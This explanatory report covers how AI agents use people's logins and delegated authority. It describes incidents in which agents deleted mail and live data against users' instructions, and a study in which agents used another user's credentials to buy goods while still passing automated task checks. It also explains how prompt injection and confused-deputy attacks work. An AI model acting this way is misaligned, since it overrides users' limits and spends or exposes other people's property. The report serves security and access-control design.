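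Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That may be right, but a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the real cause, so the "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

### An instruction that stopped working

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about it. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Krebs on Security (2026), her screenshots show her ordering it to stop by instant message.

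Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. Her method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she believes removed her instruction. She also thought the cause might be an instruction telling OpenClaw to be proactive that she had missed when deleting the others.

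In either case, the limit she set existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent had permission to delete her email the whole time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the incident to show that instructions to an agent are not necessarily enforced. If the agent had only had permission to read her mail, it could still have made its suggestions, but the mail service would have refused the deletions.

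Other agents have ignored similar instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from Replit, a software development platform, wiped a customer's live data on more than 1,200 executives even though the customer had declared a freeze on changes. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own rules also included warnings to the agent against destructive actions, but he calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

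The agent's speed made Yue's problem worse. A human assistant could also forget an instruction, but would probably not get through hundreds of emails before she could intervene. Yue had the power to shut the agent down but was too far from the computer. People also exaggerated the story as they retold it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Crawford used the case to ask who answers for an agent's mistakes, and warned that companies may blame the algorithm.

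### Instructions from strangers

No outsider interfered in any of these cases. Yan distinguishes overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent treats as an instruction.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model has no fully reliable way to tell which text has the user's authority behind it. The user's request reaches the model as text, and so do the web pages, emails and files the agent opens. If Ruth's agent searches her email for the electricity bill, it may also read a message from anyone who knows her address, and that message could contain instructions to redirect a payment. The sender doesn't need Ruth's password, because the agent already has her access.

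A fraudulent caller could also persuade Daniel that the electricity company had changed its bank details, but Daniel knows that the caller isn't Ruth. An agent may not distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's, and it may read far more material from strangers than Daniel would. Planted text can also be hidden from users. Yan warns that the developer of a malicious tool could put instructions in its description, which software reads before anyone uses the tool.

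The possible damage depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that can only read bills can't send money, whatever a stranger writes to it. An agent working in a browser where Ruth has logged in to her email, bank and patient portal could copy information from one and send it through another.

### One person's login, used for another

An agent that a stranger has redirected is a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy for a program that uses authority given by one party to benefit another, or against the first. This can also happen without an attacker. Suppose Ruth and Daniel share an assistant that saves notes from earlier sessions, including Ruth's bank login. If Daniel asks it to pay his electricity bill, it might use Ruth's login and pay from her account.

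So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested how easily this happens. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 invented users have accounts on everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. An agent can log in to these accounts and change them. The researchers separated three events that earlier tests had usually run together:

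- **Exposure:** another user's login appears in the prompt, the text that the model works from.
- **Use:** the agent acts in the other user's account.
- **Changed account:** something in that account is different afterwards, such as a new order or a sent email.

The researchers first measured how often one user's task exposed another user's login. They filled a shared memory with all 763 successful logins from the users' histories, one per note. For each of 414 tasks, a search program picked the five notes that seemed most relevant. Those notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of ways to write and search the notes, exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate memory for each user eliminated it.

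The agents rarely used the logins they found for other people's accounts. DeepSeek acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the second wording. These results were not statistically different from those from runs where the memory held only the user's own logins.

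### From exposure to harm

So and colleagues connect the three events in a formula:

Chance of harm = chance of exposure × chance of use after exposure × chance of a changed account after use

In an invented example, an assistant handles 1,000 tasks, and another user's login reaches the prompt in 800 of them. The agent uses the login in 5% of those cases (40 tasks) and changes the other user's account in half of those (20 tasks), so the chance of harm is 2% per task. A test that counted only exposure would find a problem in 80% of tasks. If different wording in the memory raised the chance of use from 5% to 90%, the chance of harm would rise to 36% with no change in exposure.

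Multiplying works because each event requires the one before it. In AppWorld, an agent can enter another user's account only with a login from its prompt, and the audited parts of the account change only when someone is logged in as that user. Where people can share files or message each other, one user's session can affect another's account without logging in to it, so the formula covers only part of the harm.

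The researchers studied the middle number, the chance of use, in a stress test. They gave agents a memory that was accurate except that one of the user's logins had been swapped for another user's working login. The user's name, email address and phone number appeared above the notes, so the only warning sign was a username that didn't match. Seven models attempted the same 35 tasks with each wording in the table. The ranges run from the lowest model's result to the highest.

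| How the memory presented the other user's login | Runs that used it, out of 35 | Runs that changed the other user's account |
|---|---|---|
| A record from "my previous sessions", no owner named | 28–33 | 4–15 |
| The same record with the owner's name at the end | 0–28 | 0–14 |
| The same, with a caution that some sessions were for other users | 0–23 | 0–12 |
| A sentence about an earlier session, no owner named | 0–20 | 0–12 |
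| The same sentence with the owner named in it | 0–1 | 0–1 |

With the unlabelled record, each model used the other person's login in 80% to 94% of runs. When the user's own login was also in memory, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. The agents were therefore most likely to misuse a login when it was the only one in memory for the app and was presented as the user's.

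### What naming the owner does

So and colleagues combined the last two rows of the table, which differ only in whether the owner is named, with results from an earlier set of 30 tasks that two of the models had attempted. Across 305 pairs of runs, naming the owner cut the number that used another person's login from 92 to one. Three of the models hardly ever misused these notes even when the owner wasn't named, so almost all of the improvement came from the other four, whose total fell from 91 to one across 200 pairs.

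So and colleagues chose this comparison as their main one after collecting most of the data, and they call the finding exploratory. The follow-up tests, which they designed in advance, support it. One used phone numbers as usernames to check whether the agents were just matching the owner's name to a similar username. DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the wrong login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it.

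A general rule reduced misuse less than naming the login's owner in the record. When the researchers added an instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the user, misuse of the unlabelled record fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, but only from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. An agent can hardly follow such a rule if its notes don't show whose login it has.

Labeling a login with its owner's name helps only if the name is correct. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name beside someone else's login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With another layout, the counts were 32 and 30. They therefore recommend that the software take the name from the session in which the owner logged in, and that developers also keep each user's memory separate. Naming owners also had a drawback when memory held only correct logins, as agents with owner-named notes completed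 three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than agents without any memory.

The name also doesn't show whether the owner has let anyone else use the login. The study by So and colleagues left out authorised delegation, so it can't show whether an agent would handle Ruth's login correctly if she had agreed to let Daniel use it to pay one bill.

### Success in the wrong account

AppWorld automatically checks whether an agent has completed a task. In 29 runs, an agent passed this check while using another person's access. In 19 of the 28 runs with full surviving records, the agent had changed the other person's account. In one of these, a user, Andrew, asked for a pair of earbuds. DeepSeek logged in to Amazon as another user, Katie, even though the note named her as the owner. It bought the earbuds with her saved card and had them sent to her address. The run passed all nine tests, so a developer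 who looked only at the test results would have counted it as a success.

Counting changed accounts also misses some harm. In the simulated Gmail, most of the agents that entered the wrong account only read the other person's mail, which left nothing for the researchers' audit to find. The agents seldom checked which account they were in. In the earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek looked up the account's profile after 12 of 98 wrong logins, and Sonnet after 5 of 116.

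The stress test can't show how often this happens to real users, because So and colleagues deliberately planted the wrong login in a record that strongly encouraged its use. AppWorld also gave the agent no way to ask the user. The researchers wrote most of the notes from templates, whereas real assistants write their own. The 80% to 94% figure is the chance of misuse under conditions chosen to produce it. How often those conditions arise depends on how many assistants keep several people's logins in one memory and how they word their notes, neither of which the study measured.

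Some real systems also check identity separately. The researchers ran a smaller test in a simulated shop where the agent must verify each customer before acting. Another customer's record appeared in the prompt in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent opened another customer's data in only one, the same number as when it had no memory.

### When someone steals the tokens

An access token protects the owner's password, but a thief can do a lot with a long-lasting token that grants broad access. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' other systems, often Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

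Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The tokens were valid, so the intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce.

One victim, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), had used the Drift chatbot to let visitors to its website contact it. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the intruder used the stolen credential to list what appeared to be every type of record in its Salesforce system and to study how its support team worked. The intruder then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The chatbot probably didn't need access to all of those cases to pass on visitors' questions.

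The stolen access lasted for days. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's system on 12 August and copied the cases on 17 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. In its first public notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't indicate that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Tokens that expired within minutes would have been less useful to the intruder, although someone still inside Drift's systems might have been able to copy new ones.

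The theft also exposed other credentials, because Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords and access keys into support requests. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder searched the stolen data for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. An agent's saved conversations could expose pasted passwords in the same way.

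The tokens still limited the damage in ways that a shared password could not. The intruder also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts, but could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Salesloft could cancel the tokens centrally without anyone changing a password, but customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to cancel each key themselves at the other service.

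Tokens helped the investigators too. Because Drift had its own connection to Salesforce, they could search the logs for Drift's activity, and Salesloft told them to suspect any use from an internet address that didn't belong to Drift. But the intruder using the token still appeared as Drift, just as Daniel would have appeared as Ruth if he had used her password.

The theft could have happened to any company that stores credentials for many customers, and the chatbot's AI played no part in it. The aggregators that kept people's bank passwords posed the same kind of risk, as does a company that holds tokens for its users' agents. Cloudflare advised other companies to give each outside tool only the access it needs, restrict the internet addresses it can connect from, and replace its credentials regularly.

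## How can an agent act for a person under its own identity?

An agent can act for a person under its own identity if the service issues it an access token that names both the agent and the person and states what the agent may do. Published internet standards cover most of what one agent needs at one service, but much less of what happens when agents pass work to other agents, especially at other organisations.

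### Booking one flight

Suppose Alice wants an AI travel agent to book one flight for at most 400 dollars, and gives it until Friday. She has an account at a booking site that stores her card. She could paste the card number into the chat and tell the agent her budget, but the budget would hold only if the agent followed her instructions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) use a similar purchase to argue that the booking service should hold the card and enforce the spending limit.

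OAuth, the standard that let many apps stop asking for passwords, can support this in seven steps:

1. The agent registers with the site's authorization server, which issues tokens, and gets its own identifier. It also creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone.
2. The agent sends Alice's browser to the server with a request to book one flight on her terms.
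3. Alice logs in on the site's own page and approves the request.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
5. The agent sends the code to the server, proves its own identity and signs a short message with its private key.
6. The server checks the code and the signature, then issues a token.
7. The agent sends the token to the booking service with a new signature. The service checks both, compares the fare with Alice's limit and charges her card.

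Another program might intercept the code in step 4. To make the code useless to anyone else, the agent sends a scrambled version of a secret in step 2 and reveals the secret itself in step 5. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, requires this safeguard, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation.

### What the token contains

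Alice's token might contain the following fields, with invented values written out in words.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Alice's account number | The person whose authority the agent uses |
| `act` (actor) | The travel agent's identifier | The party making the request |
| `aud` (audience) | The booking service's address | The service that should accept the token |
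| `authorization_details` | Book one flight, at most 400 US dollars, by Friday | The permitted action and its limits |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | The key that the agent must prove it holds |

The server signs the token, so the booking service would notice if anyone changed 400 to 4,000.

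Without the actor field, or another field that identifies the agent, this token would be an impersonation token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation as one party having another's rights within some context and being indistinguishable from them there. An impersonation token can still have a 400-dollar limit and a ten-minute life, so it would protect Alice's money about as well. But the booking service would treat the agent as Alice and record only her name in its log.

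Impersonation in this sense is a separate fault from unlimited delegation, which Ibrahim and Li also call impersonation. A token can hide the agent's identity but still tightly restrict what the agent can do, and naming the agent doesn't by itself restrict it. Alice needs a token that both names the agent and limits what it can do.

### How the token enforces Alice's terms

OAuth's original scopes are short labels, such as "book flights", with no room for a price. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) added a structured field for exact terms, such as a transfer of 45 euros to one named merchant. The service defines which terms the field can contain, and its server must refuse any it doesn't recognise. Alice can therefore set a maximum fare only if the booking site has defined a term for it.

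An agent can also ask for too much access by accident, because each action listed in one entry of a request applies to every type of data in that entry. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an app that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" gets read and write access to both. If it needs only to read contacts and add photos, it has to make two separate entries.

The key fingerprint protects against the use of a stolen token. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, which is why the intruder in the Salesloft case could use stolen ones. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tie a token to its sender. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains that the agent signs a proof naming the address it is contacting, and the server writes the fingerprint of the agent's public key into the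 token. A thief who copies only the token can't sign the next request. The method doesn't help if the thief also takes the private key, or if a planted instruction misleads the agent into signing a harmful request itself.

Because the token expires quickly, it limits the damage when other protections fail. Alice's permission lasts until Friday, but each token lasts only ten minutes, so the agent has to keep requesting new ones from the server. If Alice withdraws her permission on Wednesday, the server can refuse the next request. An agent could still book two flights within ten minutes, so to enforce the "one flight" limit, the service has to record the first booking and refuse a second.

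Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person, and may include an actor token, which identifies the program acting for them. The server can then issue a new token that identifies both and allows less than the old one. For example, the booking service might trade Alice's token for one that only lets it charge her card at a separate payment company. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. They warn that if the server doesn't check who is asking, someone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

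### Whose permission counts

The agent should be able to do only what three separate sets of permissions have in common:

Effective authority = what Alice may do ∩ what she granted ∩ what policy allows the agent

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose Alice's account lets her spend up to 2,000 dollars on any kind of travel and edit her personal details. She has given the agent permission to book one flight for at most 400 dollars, by Friday. The site's policy lets agents book flights up to 1,000 dollars but never edit personal details. The overlap between these three sets of permissions is booking one flight for at most 400 dollars, by Friday.

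The overlap can change after the server issues the token. If the site lowers Alice's own spending limit to 300 dollars on Wednesday, the agent's limit should fall to 300 too. But the agent's token still allows 400, so a service that checks only the token would let the agent spend more than Alice can.

Ibrahim and Li therefore propose checking each request against a live graph of who has authorised whom, and for what. An agent may open a file only if someone with access to it has authorised the agent, directly or through other agents. The agent must also have an active session in the right area, such as the file's project. Tokens can supply facts for the graph, but the graph determines what the agent may do at that moment.

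They prove that, in their model, every agent with access has a chain of authorisation leading back to a person who also has access. But that person may not be the one whose task the agent is doing. If Alice and her colleague Ben use the same travel agent, a service that checks only the agent's name might let it open Ben's bookings while it works for Alice. This is the confused deputy problem again. The service could catch the mistake if the agent's token named Alice as the subject, or if the agent had a separate identity for each customer.

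A related problem arises when an agent answers a group, because it may reveal information that some members aren't allowed to see. In an example from South's OpenID paper, a chief financial officer's agent reveals salaries while answering questions in a shared chat channel. The agent should use only information that everyone in the channel may read, but South knows of no standard way to determine which information that is.

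### Passing part of the task to a second agent

Suppose the travel agent finds a fare of 340 dollars and asks a ticketing agent to buy it. It can't simply forward its own token, because the ticketing agent doesn't have the private key. The ticketing agent needs a token of its own, with narrower authority:

Second agent's authority = first agent's effective authority ∩ what the first agent passes on ∩ what policy allows the second agent

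The ticketing agent's authority is an overlap of sets of permissions, so it can never exceed the travel agent's. The ticketing agent might get permission to buy that one ticket, for at most 340 dollars, within the next hour. The new token would still name Alice as the subject, and its actor field can represent the chain of agents. Alice could also limit how many times her authority can be passed on. Ibrahim and Li describe a depth limit K, where K = 0 forbids the first agent to delegate any authority and K = 1 allows one further delegation.

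There are two main ways to produce the narrower token. With token exchange, the travel agent requests it from the authorization server, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the travel agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting the server. South's OpenID paper describes this second method as better suited to loose networks of agents, but the new token is harder to cancel because the server may have no record of it.

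The server also has to check whether the second request is narrower. Comparing $340 with $400 is easy, but Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. Ibrahim and Li likewise leave this comparison to whoever designs the rules for a particular field.

Limiting what each token allows doesn't limit the total across tokens. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 review, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and authorises two purchasing agents to buy one each. Each purchasing agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items. Alice could end up with two flights in the same way.

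Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the single permitted purchase before buying. The system checks that the purchase is still available and reserves it in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim it. Retries can also lead to duplicate purchases. If a purchase times out, a conventional program can resend the request with the same reference number, and the service can recognise the duplicate. An AI agent may instead switch to another seller or split the purchase, so the second attempt no longer looks like the first.

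### When Alice changes her mind

If Alice cancels her permission on Wednesday, the ticketing agent should lose its authority too, because all of it came from her. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange happens once and creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A company can build its system to pass cancellations along, but the standard doesn't require it. If the system doesn't do this, the ticketing agent can keep buying until its token expires.

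South's OpenID paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that services can use to alert each other to security events, such as withdrawn access. It also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, which would cap the damage the agent could do before the alert arrives.

Cancellation is simpler in Ibrahim and Li's graph. Removing the link between Alice and the travel agent also breaks the path to the ticketing agent, which then fails its next check unless it has another authorisation. If Ben has also authorised the ticketing agent, it should keep working for him. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that applies this rule by letting a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path remains.

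Neither method can undo a completed purchase. Zhou and Zhang note that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the booking service hasn't replied, the system should treat the flight as possibly bought until it can confirm whether the purchase went through.

### How the proposals differ

The four papers agree that agents need their own identities and limited authority, but they differ on where to record that authority. South and colleagues use three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token signed by the user, refers to the other two and states the limits. In the flight example above, the booking site's server issues the token. Under this scheme, Alice would sign the delegation token herself, so any service that trusts her identity provider could check that she authorised the agent.

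The token that describes the agent can also list the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal but can't process video. The portal treats the agent as if it could see everything the doctor can, and the agent makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

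| Proposal | Where the agent's authority comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2025) | A delegation token that the user signs | Design and worked examples |
| South's OpenID paper (October 2025) | Existing OAuth tokens that name user and agent | Review of standards, with scenarios |
| Ibrahim and Li (June 2026) | A live graph of people, agents and resources | Proofs, and speed tests on artificial data |
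| Zhou and Zhang (November 2026) | Tokens, shared records and checks that have to work together | Review of other researchers' systems |

Ibrahim and Li's speed tests are the only new measurements in the four papers. They added agents to simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest case, the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents, but the median stayed under 7 milliseconds. Delays of that size wouldn't bother someone booking a flight. The researchers verified only a small set of decisions by hand, and they didn't test the system with working AI agents or attackers. The proofs help only if every action passes through a program that consults the graph.

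None of the four papers tested whether people like Alice would use such a system instead of sharing a password. Experience with patient portals suggests that this depends heavily on how easy the system is to set up.

### A permitted booking can still be wrong

A valid token shows that Alice authorised the agent to book a flight, but not that she would want the flight it chose. Suppose she is visiting her sister in Portland, Oregon, and the agent books a 380-dollar flight to Portland, Maine. The booking satisfies every term in the token. Adding the destination to the token would prevent this mistake, but Alice can't list every preference in advance.

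The token can also leave out terms she approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to one person. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail service accepts a message to anyone. They propose testing whether the credentials and checks together allow only what the user approved. A booking site that supports only a "book flights" label would fail this test unless something else enforced the 400-dollar limit.

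Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to preserve evidence of what the user wanted. According to South's OpenID paper, the user signs a record of the original instruction and later signs the specific purchase. If the user approved the task in advance, the agent can create the purchase record itself, as long as the purchase meets the conditions exactly. These records would help settle a dispute over what Alice asked for, but an agent with an incomplete instruction could still book her a trip to Maine by mistake.

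Limits help when a stranger misleads the agent. They would stop a malicious web page from making Alice's agent spend $4,000, but the page could still steer it to a bad flight for $399.

### When the plan changes

Alice's permission may stop fitting the task once the agent starts work. She authorised only a flight, but the agent might find no flight under 400 dollars and a train for 90. Critics of fixed tokens argue that nobody can predict every action an agent will need to take, and NIST's project lists this as an open question. A broad permission would let the agent adapt but expose more of Alice's account.

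Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for a plan that fits the permission it already has, and ask for more permission or offer a more limited result only if it finds none. They also distinguish information that helps the agent choose from information that changes what it may do. For example, the agent can use a trusted list of airports to choose the right code for Portland, but it can't treat a web page's recommendation of travel insurance as permission to buy any.

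If the agent needs more authority, it can ask Alice on her phone and continue with other work while it waits. South's OpenID paper recommends an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for these requests. People who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

### Turning a sentence into exact limits

Even Alice's short instruction is ambiguous. "By Friday" could mean that the agent must book by Friday or that Alice must arrive by then, and the 400 dollars may or may not include a checked bag. A person could ask her what she meant, but a server needs an exact date, time and amount.

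South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language aren't reliable enough to enforce security on their own. They recommend having a model translate these instructions into formal rules, which the user reviews before ordinary software enforces them. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on the files for one project but not the financial folders. The model lists the folders the agent may and may not open, and the user corrects the list.

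The weak point is the user's review of the rules. South and colleagues admit that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long lists, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing broader rules. They leave testing the translation to future work. They also find it easier to restrict which files or accounts an agent can reach than to define a task, because a computer can list files more easily than it can interpret "prepare a report". Restricting access suits document work better than Alice's flight, where the danger is in how the agent uses an account it is supposed to reach.

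### Chains that cross organisations

Delegation is easiest when one organisation controls the logins, the agents and the services. South's OpenID paper finds that existing standards work well there. Its contrasting example is a financial adviser's agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single organisation can vouch for the customer, the agent and the permission at all three. Ibrahim and Li avoid the problem by assuming that all their agents can use one central authority.

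One draft standard would let an agent exchange a token from one organisation for a token that another accepts, keeping the names of the original user and agent. The two organisations would still have to trust each other's tokens and agree on what the permissions mean. McGuinness (2026) adds in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards provide no consistent way to describe the agent across different types of token.

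Better tracing can also reduce privacy. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider handling every login could see which services a person's agents use and build a detailed profile. If Alice's agent logged in through the same provider to book her flight, hotel and medical appointment, that provider could connect all three. Techniques that reveal only the necessary facts could reduce this risk, but they are hard to combine with existing login systems.

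### Internet standards and NIST's project

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has approved three of the main pieces that Alice's booking needs. All three are "proposed standards", meaning they have passed public review and companies can build on them. Several additions for agents are still drafts.

When Alice's agent visits a new booking site, it may not know how to write a price limit in the format the site requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for software to look up the format and to learn what is missing when a site refuses a request. Without it, the companies running the agent and the site have to agree on the format beforehand.

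| Document | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* | A way to trade tokens and name both user and agent | Proposed standard, January 2020 |
| Rich authorization requests | Exact terms such as amounts and payees | Proposed standard, May 2023 |
| DPoP | A link between a token and its holder's key | Proposed standard, September 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | An updated version of the core standard | Draft |
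| McGuinness's actor profile | A consistent way to describe agents in tokens | Draft, April 2026 |
| Zehavi's metadata proposal | A way to look up which terms a service accepts | Draft, June 2026 |

NIST plans to show companies how to combine such standards by building example systems from commercial products and publishing a practical guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the project in February and invited comments until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

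In mid-November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), was still listed as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses and was accepting further feedback with no fixed deadline. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in much of the project page.

The first phase would probably leave out Alice's booking. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with agents inside companies, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They excluded outside agents from untrusted sources and said that later phases might cover agents working for individuals. In August, NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo explained that consumer agents are harder because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance,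 an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that link agents to their users, but Fisher and Galluzzo said that work was in its early phases.

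## What can be done when a website accepts only the user's own login?

If a website accepts only the user's own login, the user can hide the password from the agent or make the agent work through an intermediary that limits its actions. The website could also give agents their own sessions, which is the only option that reliably shows the site when an agent is acting. US law has not settled whether the user's permission is enough if the site doesn't want agents at all. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon would probably lose a hacking claim against the maker of a shopping agent, but Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

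Online shops are a typical case. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, cite their earlier case study, which found that shops have no standard way to let an agent buy things for a customer. Most don't let customers set limits for an agent, and their login pages are designed for a person to be present.

### Filling in a password the agent can't see

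Suppose Ruth wants an agent to reorder printer ink from a shop that keeps her card on file and has only one kind of account, the customer's. She could use a credential broker, which is software that holds her password and uses it for the agent without showing it to the agent. In October 2026 the password manager 1Password announced a broker called 1Password for Agents. McNeal (2026), in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*, quotes the company's description of how it works:

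1. The agent reaches the shop's login form and uses its own digital key to prove its identity to 1Password.
2. 1Password shows Ruth which login the agent needs and why, and she approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, 1Password enters the password directly into the form. It can also enter a one-time code.
4. Once the shop accepts the login, 1Password removes the password so that the agent can't read or reuse it.

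The company also says the agent cannot access Ruth's other saved passwords. At launch the broker worked with two agents, Grok and Meta's Muse, and 1Password planned to add others, including ChatGPT. OpenAI's separate login form and Google's password manager already hid passwords in a similar way, but each worked only with its own company's agent.

These security claims come from 1Password itself. The fourth step suggests that the password sits briefly in a page the agent is operating. If so, the password stays secret only if the agent's software also cannot read the form during that time.

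If the broker works as described, it prevents several problems with giving an agent a password. Ruth's password doesn't end up in a saved conversation or in the agent's memory. The agent can't try it on other sites where she has reused it, and a thief who breaks into the agent company's systems won't find it there. The agent also has to ask Ruth again the next time it needs to log in.

The broker protects Ruth much less once the agent is logged in to her shop account. The agent can buy anything with her saved card, read her past orders or change the delivery address. Many sites require the current password to set a new one, which would stop this agent from changing hers. But if the agent is logged in to Ruth's email, it could request a password-reset link for another account and open it, much as the assistant in the university study used a banking PIN from an employer's inbox.

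Logging in also creates a new credential, the session cookie. An agent that can read the browser's stored files could copy the cookie and use it until the session ends, without seeing the password.

Ruth can withdraw future access without changing her password by refusing the agent's next request, but the current session stays open until it expires or she logs it out. The shop's records will show only Ruth. However, each agent has its own key, so 1Password can identify which one requested a login, much as the university IT team's vault recorded who took out a password.

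### An intermediary that carries out approved actions

A stricter intermediary holds the session as well as the password. The agent sends it a request, such as an order for one black cartridge, and the intermediary checks the request, places the order and reports the result. The agent never operates the account directly, so it can't browse Ruth's order history.

DelegaTEE, a 2018 system for human delegates, held an account owner's password and enforced the limits she set. It ran in a protected area of a computer's processor, so even the person operating the computer could not read the password.

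MiniScope applies a similar idea to AI agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, then passes on the agent's requests for one session without giving the agent a reusable credential. They also describe SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. If Ruth had approved one cartridge for 30 dollars, the custodian should refuse an order for two cartridges.

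Both designs work only if every request goes through the intermediary. If Ruth's agent can also use a browser where she is logged in to the shop, it can bypass the intermediary and order there. The limits also can't be finer than the permissions the intermediary recognises. MiniScope chooses among existing roles, so if the narrowest role covers all purchases, it can't restrict the agent to buying ink.

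This is harder on ordinary shopping sites because they offer pages and buttons rather than a list of operations, so an intermediary has to work out which click spends money. ceLLMate, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, checks the requests a browser sends to a website, since a purchase request looks different from a search request. Its accuracy depends on how well its rules match those requests. Someone would have to write rules for each site and probably update them when the site changed, as with screen scraping.

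An intermediary that held many people's logins would also attract thieves, as Salesloft did. Keeping the intermediary on Ruth's own computer would avoid this, but the agent should then run under a separate computer account so that it can't read the intermediary's files.

### A separate session for the agent

A website can do better than either kind of intermediary, because it controls what each session may do. Kim and Kim built a demonstration shop that gives agents their own logins. An authorization server issues temporary keys, and the shop uses them to recognise agents. For Ruth, it would work as follows:

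1. Ruth asks the server to create a key for her agent and states whether her trust in it is high, medium or low.
2. The server creates the key and sends Ruth its reference number, which she gives to the agent.
3. The agent uses the number to collect the key. The server checks that the agent belongs to the right trust group and hands over the key only once.
4. The shop's login page displays a random 32-digit number. The agent combines this number with the key to calculate a code, and sends the code to the shop.
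5. The shop gets the key from the server and does the same calculation. If the two codes match, it opens a session for the agent.

The agent never needs Ruth's password. The random number changes at each login, so a thief could not reuse a copied code.

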